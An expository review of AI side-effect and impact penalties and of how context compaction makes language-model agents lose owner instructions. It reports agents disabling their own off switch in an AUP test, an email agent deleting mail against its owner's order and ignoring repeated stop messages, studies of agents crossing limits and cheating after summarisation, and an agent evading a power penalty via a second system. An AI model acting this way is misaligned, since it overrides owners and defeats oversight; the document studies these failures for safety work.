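Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues introduce, counts the states that an action puts out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the agent's best chance of getting from state x to state y, usually discounted for the number of steps. The deviation is

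d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ over all N states y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 ).

A simpler measure penalizes the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline state. An agent that has broken one vase already receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred adds nothing. The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage. To compute it, the agent must tell states apart and know which states it can reach from which others.

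Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a set of n auxiliary rewards, which need have nothing to do with the task. In the form used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the penalty is

(λ/n) × Σ over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |,

where λ is its weight, ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a. The agent has to perceive whatever affects its ability to earn these rewards.

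AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power. In one test, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the penalty was measured against a baseline in which the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone.

### When the code leaves out the vase

Suppose the delivery robot's world has four states, one for each combination of two rooms and a vase that is whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only two, so relative reachability without discounting gives a deviation of 2/4, or 0.5. A code that records only the room has two states, and the robot can reach both even after breaking the vase, so the deviation computed from this code is 0.

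The same happens with the other measures. Let f be an encoder that discards all information about the vase, and let s and s′ be two states that differ only in whether the vase is broken. Then f(s) = f(s′) = z, and any deviation computed from the code compares z with itself. Every variable calculated from z has the same value in both cases, and the robot can reach the same codes and earn the same amount of any auxiliary reward. The robot may still incur a penalty for moving, but it would incur the same penalty in an empty corridor. Increasing the penalty's weight makes the robot more reluctant to move but no more careful with vases.

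A designer's list of variables can avoid this problem if it includes the vase and the robot's model of the world covers vases in general. A robot that can't see the vase, but knows that one is there in 10% of deliveries, would predict a 10% chance of breaking it on the short route. The penalty would apply to that risk on every delivery and, if heavy enough, would make the robot always take the detour, like the blind robot with the corrected reward.

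Armstrong and Levinstein regard some ignorance as an advantage. If a system can't predict a variable well, it will assign similar probabilities to the variable's values whether or not anyone turns the system on. Small accidental effects then mostly drop out of the penalty, leaving the large deliberate ones. But if the robot breaks a vase because it couldn't foresee the accident, the penalty will probably miss that too.

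### A random reward in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP with a learned code in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid, can create or destroy cells, and earns rewards for making grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, so they are the equivalent of the vase. The side-effect score measures how far the final positions of the green cells differ from where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

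Training has three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, learns to summarise shrunken greyscale pictures of the game in a single number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learns Q, the amount of this reward the agent can earn after each action.
3. A new policy trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent can learn the task before the penalty becomes heavy.

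The first two stages never use the task reward. Turner and colleagues compared the result with PPO trained on the task reward alone. They also tried a simple penalty on the number of cells that differ from the start of the game.

| Task | AUP side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP reward, compared with PPO | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
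| Make grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Make grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty protected green cells well in the first three tasks because little changed unless the agent changed it. In the fourth task, yellow cells kept appearing, the penalty counted them against the agent, and the agent mostly wandered. The simple penalty is also as large for moving a crate as for any other change, whereas AUP's penalty was small for moves the agent could undo.

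Another version of AUP replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken image. It cut side effects by 48% in the yellow-cell task, but did worse than the autoencoder version in all four tasks. In the red-cell task, it was no better than PPO. The autoencoder's learned representation therefore seems to have helped.

Turner and colleagues also varied the size of the code in the first task. The code had 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and a random weighted sum of them served as the auxiliary reward. In most conditions, larger codes led to more side effects, apparently because the agent had trouble learning to earn the more complicated rewards. But with a one-number code, task reward fell as the number of training levels grew, perhaps because one number can't describe many different levels. When every game used a new level, a code of 16 numbers could reduce side effects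 considerably without lowering the task reward.

Adding more auxiliary rewards did not help either. The agent did well with one and poorly with four or eight, although one of the small grid games in earlier work had required about five. Increasing the penalty's weight made the agent more cautious, and at high weights it stopped moving altogether.

### Why one number was enough

AUP's success is consistent with the argument about the vase, even though one number can't record where all the green cells are. The number served only as the auxiliary reward. The network that estimated Q took the state of the game, including the green cells, as its input. Destroying a pattern could therefore change how much auxiliary reward the agent was able to earn, even if nothing in the code represented that pattern. The robot's penalty is zero because it also has to estimate value from the compressed code.

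Training also did not push the code to leave out green cells, because the autoencoder learned to reconstruct whole pictures, in which a green cell counts as much as any other cell of the same brightness. An encoder trained to predict only the task reward could have left them out. The experiment therefore shows that a very small code can support a useful penalty, but it does not test task-relative compression. A direct test would replace the autoencoder with an encoder trained on the task reward, and then also use that encoder's code as the input to the network for Q.

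Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many different rewards harder to earn at once, so one random reward can stand in for the rest. They suggest that the penalty may also have helped the agent learn its task, since the agent earned more reward than PPO in two tasks. Neither explanation is settled. The results varied with the set of levels, and the agents played the levels they had trained on. When the researchers reran the default settings on the first task while testing code sizes, the agent's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28% in the main experiment. They also warn that an agent's effects on distant parts of the world may not show up in its auxiliary values.

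### Air molecules and poisonous gas

An impact measure can also fail by counting too much. Every action moves air molecules and gives off a little heat, and if a measure were based on the full physical state, such changes would make up most of the measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that it hardly matters if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be.

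Describing only large objects doesn't solve this. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so alter the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that someone has to specify which changes matter to people, which researchers had hoped would be much easier than specifying human values in full.

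Compression can keep irrelevant changes out of the impact penalty. An agent that can't perceive how air molecules are arranged, for example, isn't penalized for rearranging them. People can't perceive this either, but an agent limited to human perception could miss a poisonous gas that people can't detect and would want to avoid. A description that merges all states into one gives every action an impact of zero. The ideal description would keep every difference that affects what people value and merge all the others, but building it exactly would require knowing what people value.

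Turner replies that impact depends on what agents can achieve, not on how much the state of the world changes. Relative reachability gives the maximum penalty to an action that rotates a distant, unreachable shell of the universe, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the old orientation. Yet the rotation hardly affects anybody's goals, whereas ruining the planet would affect nearly all of them. Similarly, a permanent patch of yellow paint on a wall rules out many states but few goals. Even an agent with the arbitrary goal of avoiding yellow pixels in its camera image could look at another wall. On this view, random auxiliary rewards can be good enough for measuring impact, because gaining or losing a lot of power changes an agent's ability to achieve almost any goal.

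This is more convincing for an AI that might seize power than for a robot near a vase. Breaking the vase hardly changes the robot's power, and a penalty that allows the yellow paint may also allow the broken vase. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. A robot doesn't breathe, so gas could fill a room without affecting where the robot can go or what its camera can see. Even with a gas sensor, the robot might not be penalized for releasing the gas unless one of its auxiliary rewards depended on the sensor's reading.

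The agent also has to estimate its abilities from its own representation, so Turner's approach still depends on the choice of variables, though less. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent penalized for gaining power might build a second system and let that system gain the power.

### Keeping whatever the agent can control

Side effects are changes that the agent makes, so an encoder could keep everything the agent can affect, whatever the reward. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, aim for a representation of this kind. It should contain whatever the agent can control, such as an object that a robot arm can move, and whatever affects that control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. Their method, AC-State, looks at two observations k steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between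 them. It minimises

−log P( a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k ),

where f is the encoder and x_t is the observation at time t. Among the encoders that predict equally well, it prefers the one with the fewest distinct codes. No reward is involved.

In a test with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, looking several steps ahead helped AC-State tell all nine apart. A version that looked only one step ahead gave three of the positions the same code, and an autoencoder confused positions that looked alike. AC-State also ignored a television, flashing lights and moving toys in the background.

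Looking further ahead should also help an encoder keep the vase, which it can leave out if it only predicts actions from one step to the next. Several steps after the delivery robot sets off, it is in the left room whichever route it took. If the vase was whole before and is now in pieces, the robot must have taken the short route. Because the vase helps predict the earlier action, training favors keeping it. The clouds outside never help predict an action, so the encoder drops them. An impact penalty computed from this representation could protect the vase, but the robot would still be unprepared if a new skylight made the clouds matter.

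Lamb and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this example, because their proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps, which they acknowledge rules out irreversible changes. In practice, a robot that breaks its only vase also gets just one example of the event, and all its later observations show a broken vase. The theory also assumes a limited number of states, which excludes robots that handle many objects. The main tests tracked the position of an arm or a moving agent, not damage to its surroundings.

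The Denoised MDP method of Wang and colleagues makes the opposite choice and treats the bird on the windowsill as noise. It divides a world model's representation into x, for what is both controllable and relevant to reward, y, for what changes on its own, and z, for whatever has no influence on the reward, including the bird. All three parts help to reconstruct the image, but the policy uses only x. Training can penalize information in x more heavily than information in y or z, which pushes the bird into z. In one of their tests, x contained only the positions of the robot and its target.

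The model as a whole may therefore still record the bird even though the policy has no access to it. A designer could compute an impact penalty from x and z together and train the policy on it, but the policy would also need access to z to avoid being as blind as the delivery robot. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant without z that keeps everything controllable, whether or not it affects reward, which is closer to what Lamb and colleagues want. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) keeps both controllable and uncontrollable features, in separate parts of the code, so in principle it can represent both the vase and the clouds.

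This separation is harder with real distractions than in the diagrams. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* reports that Denoised MDPs performed only moderately well in scenes with distractions, and that their results varied more than those of other methods.

### Skills that leave other variables alone

If the state already lists the right variables, an agent can learn to leave most of them alone before it has a task. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, have an agent practise skills without any task reward. Each skill has one or more target variables, and its reward is

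(control over the target variables) − ℓ(change in all other variables).

The penalty ℓ compares the non-target variables at the start and end of the skill, with each variable scaled to count about equally. The agent later learns to combine these skills to complete a task.

In one of their grid games, ForageWorld, the agent collects resources and destroys any plant it walks over. The researchers rewarded it only for collecting the resources and reaching a corner. Agents with focused skills learned to do this without destroying plants, while agents with ordinary skills destroyed plants as they earned the reward. In MudWorld, the agent has to walk through mud to fetch treasure and then leaves muddy tracks. Only agents with focused skills learned to wash and keep the number of muddy cells below five, and they failed when the researchers set the penalty to zero. The state recorded how many cells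 were muddy but not which ones, so a fairly coarse variable was enough.

The researchers also compared their penalty with DUSDi, an earlier method that minimises the mutual information between a skill and the variables it should leave alone. They explain the difference with a robot arm near a cup of coffee. If every skill knocks over the cup, the cup's final state contains no information about which skill the robot used, so the mutual information is zero even though the coffee spills every time. In ForageWorld and MudWorld, agents with DUSDi skills destroyed plants and failed to clean off the mud.

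The penalty works only because the designers supplied the variables. ForageWorld's state includes a separate entry for each of its three plants. Without those entries, ℓ would be zero when a plant died, as in the delivery robot's corridor. The penalty also compares each skill's outcome with its starting state, so it counts changes the agent didn't cause. These small games have almost no such changes, but in the sushi restaurant, an agent learning a skill for reaching the door could lower its penalty by stopping the customer from eating. Colaço Carr and colleagues hope to extend the method to other kinds of state abstraction.

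## Language-model agents that summarise their own history

An agent built on a large language model keeps most of its working memory as text, so a person can see what it has kept and dropped. The model only reads and writes text. A program around it, called a scaffold, carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a file or searching an inbox, and adds the results to the text. At each step the model rereads the whole history, called the agent's context, which includes the owner's instructions, the model's own reasoning, and every command and result so far. The context window is the most text a model can read at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

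Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single run of some recent tests produces several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models' context windows can hold. Most scaffolds handle this with compaction. When the window is nearly full, typically at 90% to 95%, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work so far, deletes the history, and lets the model continue from the summary. Some scaffolds also clear old command results or old reasoning.

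In the terms used for the delivery robot, the history is the observation O, the summary is the representation Z, and the next command is the action A. If a fact is missing from the summary, the model can't get it back by thinking about the summary for longer. But engineers usually ask the model for a summary that will let it continue the task, and leave it to decide what to include, rather than training the summariser on a reward.

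After compaction, the model also keeps what it learned in training, so an agent that has lost its whole history still knows that people care about their email. The theorems about agents that can reach many goals give some reason to expect general knowledge like this, but not knowledge of what one owner asked for that morning. The agent can often look things up again, too. Rereading a file on disk is like taking a second look at the raw camera image, because the agent can act on a fact without getting it from the summary.

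### The price of looking things up again

Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured how much agents rely on this second look. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks in a simulated project. Three of its tools looked up information, such as which tasks had to come first and whether a resource was free. A fourth attempted a task. Some obstacles appeared only when the agent made an attempt, such as a task that failed a set number of times before it worked.

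Liu varied only the history that the model received, and kept the project, opening instructions, tools and model the same. In the main comparison, the agent got either the full history or only its most recent part, with everything earlier deleted. The table shows averages for DeepSeek-V4-Flash over ten projects.

| History kept | Tasks completed | Look-ups | Attempts to carry out a task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
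| All | 83% | 22.2 | 17.3 |
| 40% | 81% | 33.3 | 16.4 |
| 20% | 72% | 55.1 | 16.3 |
| 10% | 66% | 63.2 | 13.9 |

Completion fell significantly only when the agent kept 10% of the history, but look-ups had already risen significantly at 20%. For GPT-5.5, keeping 20% tripled the look-ups, from 21.0 to 63.9, while completion went from 80% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who compared only completion scores would conclude that the deletion had done no harm.

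Which information the agent kept mattered more than how much it kept. When Liu replaced the deleted turns with a digest of the facts the agent had observed, still within the 20% limit, DeepSeek completed 83% of tasks with 19.5 look-ups, about the same as with the full history. A fixed procedure extracted these facts, so the result doesn't show that a summary written by a model would do as well.

Liu also separates state the agent can query again, such as the order of the tasks, from state that exists only in the history, such as a constraint revealed by a failed attempt. In another batch of runs with 20% of the history, DeepSeek made 72.9 tool calls and completed 66% of tasks. Restoring the queryable state cut the calls to 35.8, slightly fewer than with the full history, and raised completion to 80%. Restoring the history-only state raised completion to 78% but left the calls at 69.0. Without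 the history-only state, the agent may have to run into the same constraint again, which uses up a turn in a simulated project but could lose an email in somebody's inbox.

When Liu replaced the queryable facts in DeepSeek's digest with invented ones about tasks and resources that didn't exist, look-ups rose from 20.4 to 31.9, more than with no digest. Completion did not change significantly. GPT-5.5 also made more look-ups with the false digest than with the true one, but not more than with no digest.

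The extra look-ups did not appear in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where the agent can generally see what it needs by looking around. But the agent completed only 10% of the tasks even with its full history, so the game gives little evidence of how summarising affects completion.

In the simulated project, the agent always knew that it should look, because its opening instructions to discover prerequisites and respect constraints survived every deletion. The facts it lost were also all useful for the task. By contrast, an agent that has lost an instruction to wait may have no sign that anything is missing, and it can finish its task without the instruction.

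### Forgetting reasoning that has done its work

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, give a condition under which deleting part of the history changes nothing. Let Z_t be what the agent keeps at step t, such as files, commands and their results, and W_t the reasoning it deletes. Let π be the policy with the full history and π̃ the policy after deletion. If there is a rule q such that, at every point the agent can reach,

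π_t(a | Z_t, W_t) = q_t(a | Z_t) = π̃_t(a | Z_t),

then both policies lead to every possible course of events with the same probability. In other words, the deleted reasoning must make no difference to the next action, given what the agent has kept.

This requirement is stricter than sufficiency for a reward, because two agents can earn the same reward even if only one of them breaks vases. Two agents that meet this requirement break vases equally often. If the policies' action probabilities differ by at most ε_t at step t, the expected final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most the sum of the ε_t. A difference of 1% at each of 50 steps could therefore change the expected score by up to 0.5.

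Wang, Luo and colleagues tested a method that deletes the most predictable 80% of the blocks in each stretch of reasoning, as judged by a second, smaller model. Over 260 tasks, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718 and the agent read 25.5% fewer input tokens. The whole gain came from security tasks, where the reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. The reward fell from 0.770 to 0.706 on coding tasks and by smaller amounts on office and web tasks. On a subset of 80 tasks, the method scored 0.738, deleting all the reasoning scored 0.718, and the unmodified agent scored 0.627, so choosing which blocks to delete accounts for little of the improvement.

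More controlled tests fit the idea that an agent can do without its earlier reasoning once the conclusions are stored elsewhere. In office tasks paused midway, an agent that kept only its latest reasoning scored 0.872, the same as one that kept all of it, while deleting only the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760. After the agent had written the relevant code to a file, deleting its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, though it then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning. In another test, the agent had already seen an error message. It went straight to editing the code in all nine runs where the message stayed visible, but when the message was hidden, it ran another command and got the same error in all nine.

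### The email agent that lost its instruction to wait

An owner's instruction may be stored only in the conversation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had been working on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent started deleting email. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop several times over about two minutes while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

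The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes its account to her. Another user suggested that instructions to be proactive were to blame. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. Losing an old instruction also doesn't explain why her new messages had no effect.

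Yue called it a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. If her explanation is right, this was also a case of distribution shift, because the test inbox never filled the context window and so could not reveal the problem.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation 100 times. They told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to delete them, compacted its history at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted email without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the rule survived. The model's general caution may have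 helped in the sessions where the agent left the email alone without the rule, but it was clearly not a reliable substitute.

### Which instructions summaries drop

Salle and colleagues measured the same kind of loss in stronger models on long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored nearly the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. On a test of replicating research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction.

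In one of the programming tests, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, using the internet, or wrapping the original. Although the summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so nothing restores a lost rule. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

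Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and that it needs these rules "only to continue correctly". They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. After compaction, an agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but the files may not record which folder it was told not to touch.

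Salle and colleagues observed cheating that began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not cause it. They point out that the cheating could instead have caused the rules to be lost, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

Estimates of how many instructions survive summarisation vary widely. Summaries in the real coding sessions kept 81% of instructions. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% survived on average, but they mostly tested smaller models, inserted the instructions into long transcripts, and included two compression methods that kept almost none. On one set of agent transcripts, summaries kept about 90% of instructions at a length of 10,000 tokens but far fewer at 100,000.

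Wang and colleagues address this problem by storing instructions separately. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting instruction into a list, which the scaffold attaches to each summary. In three settings, between 90% and 95% of the instructions reached the list. The agent answered between 93% and 96% of test questions in line with its instructions, up from about 54% without the list. Since each question had two options, 54% is close to chance.

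### Instructions the agent can still read

An instruction can also stay in the context and have no effect. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted email without authorisation in 13 sessions, down from 30. Liu cites earlier work in which a keyword search found 82% to 93% of the facts in compacted text but the model recalled at most 7% of them. This resembles the inattentional blindness of a driver who misses a cyclist, although the owner's rule was not unexpected.

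*Governance Decay* (2026) studies rules that compaction deletes, and treats loss of attention as a separate mechanism. It cites another study in which agents became less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grew longer, and that study attributes the decline to fading attention. A better summary prevents deletion, but it may not help if the agent pays too little attention to a rule that is still in its context.

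Other results suggest that deletion is the main problem. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares the full history with two compacted versions, one that keeps the limits on what the agent may do and one that omits them. Agents crossed those limits in 87% of cases with the version that omitted them, and in 0% with either the full history or the version that kept them. The comparison covers four "high-yield" domains, presumably ones where violations were common, so 87% is not an estimate for ordinary use. It does show that a shorter history need not be dangerous if it keeps the limits.

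### Merging situations that permit the same actions

An agent could instead choose what to keep by asking which actions are safe. In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) propose a check that runs before an agent does anything with outside effects. The check lists the possible worlds that fit the evidence, such as one where a folder holds temporary files and one where colleagues now share it. It permits only actions that are safe in every listed world. If an action is unsafe in some of them, the agent looks for a low-effort test that would rule those worlds out. If that fails, the agent waits, asks a person, or gives up.

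Let Γ(ω) be the set of actions that are safe in world ω. Two worlds are safety-equivalent if Γ is the same in both, and the method merges them. If W is the list of worlds, the permitted actions are

C(W) = { a : a is in Γ(ω) for every ω in W }.

Akewar and Ranjan prove that keeping only one world from each group of equivalent worlds doesn't change C(W). Worlds in the same group permit the same actions, so removing the duplicates can't change which actions all worlds permit.

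For the delivery robot, this rule keeps almost the opposite information from the one-bit encoder. It keeps whether a vase is in the short corridor, because then only the long route is safe, whereas otherwise both routes are. But it doesn't distinguish parcels for the left room from parcels for the right, because delivering to the wrong room breaks nothing. A state can be sufficient for a task without being sufficient for safety, and a robot that has to be both useful and careful needs to know both where the parcel goes and whether the vase is there.

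If the list contains the true world with probability at least 1 − α, the check permits an unsafe action with probability at most α. The list may also fail because nobody thought of the true world. If that happens with probability β, the bound becomes

β + (1 − β)α,

or 14.5% for α = 5% and β = 10%. An email agent that has lost its owner's instruction faces this second risk. If it builds its list from the summary alone, it may never consider a world in which the owner told it to wait.

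Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a small simulator. They set α = 5% and always included the true world among those considered. Acting on the most plausible world was unsafe in 41.2% of cases. The full method was unsafe in 2.6% and completed 97.4% of tasks, using about one test for every two tasks. Without the tests, it was just as safe but completed only 44.7%, because it usually declined to act. The simulator contained no language model, and its designers specified by hand which actions were safe.

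The proposition takes Γ as given, so someone must already know which actions are safe in each world. If Γ lists the short corridor as always safe, the method merges the worlds with and without a vase, and the robot drives through the vase. The merging is also exact only for the actions under consideration. Two worlds that permit the same actions now may differ once the agent considers a new action, so the agent has to keep the underlying evidence and rebuild the list before each decision.
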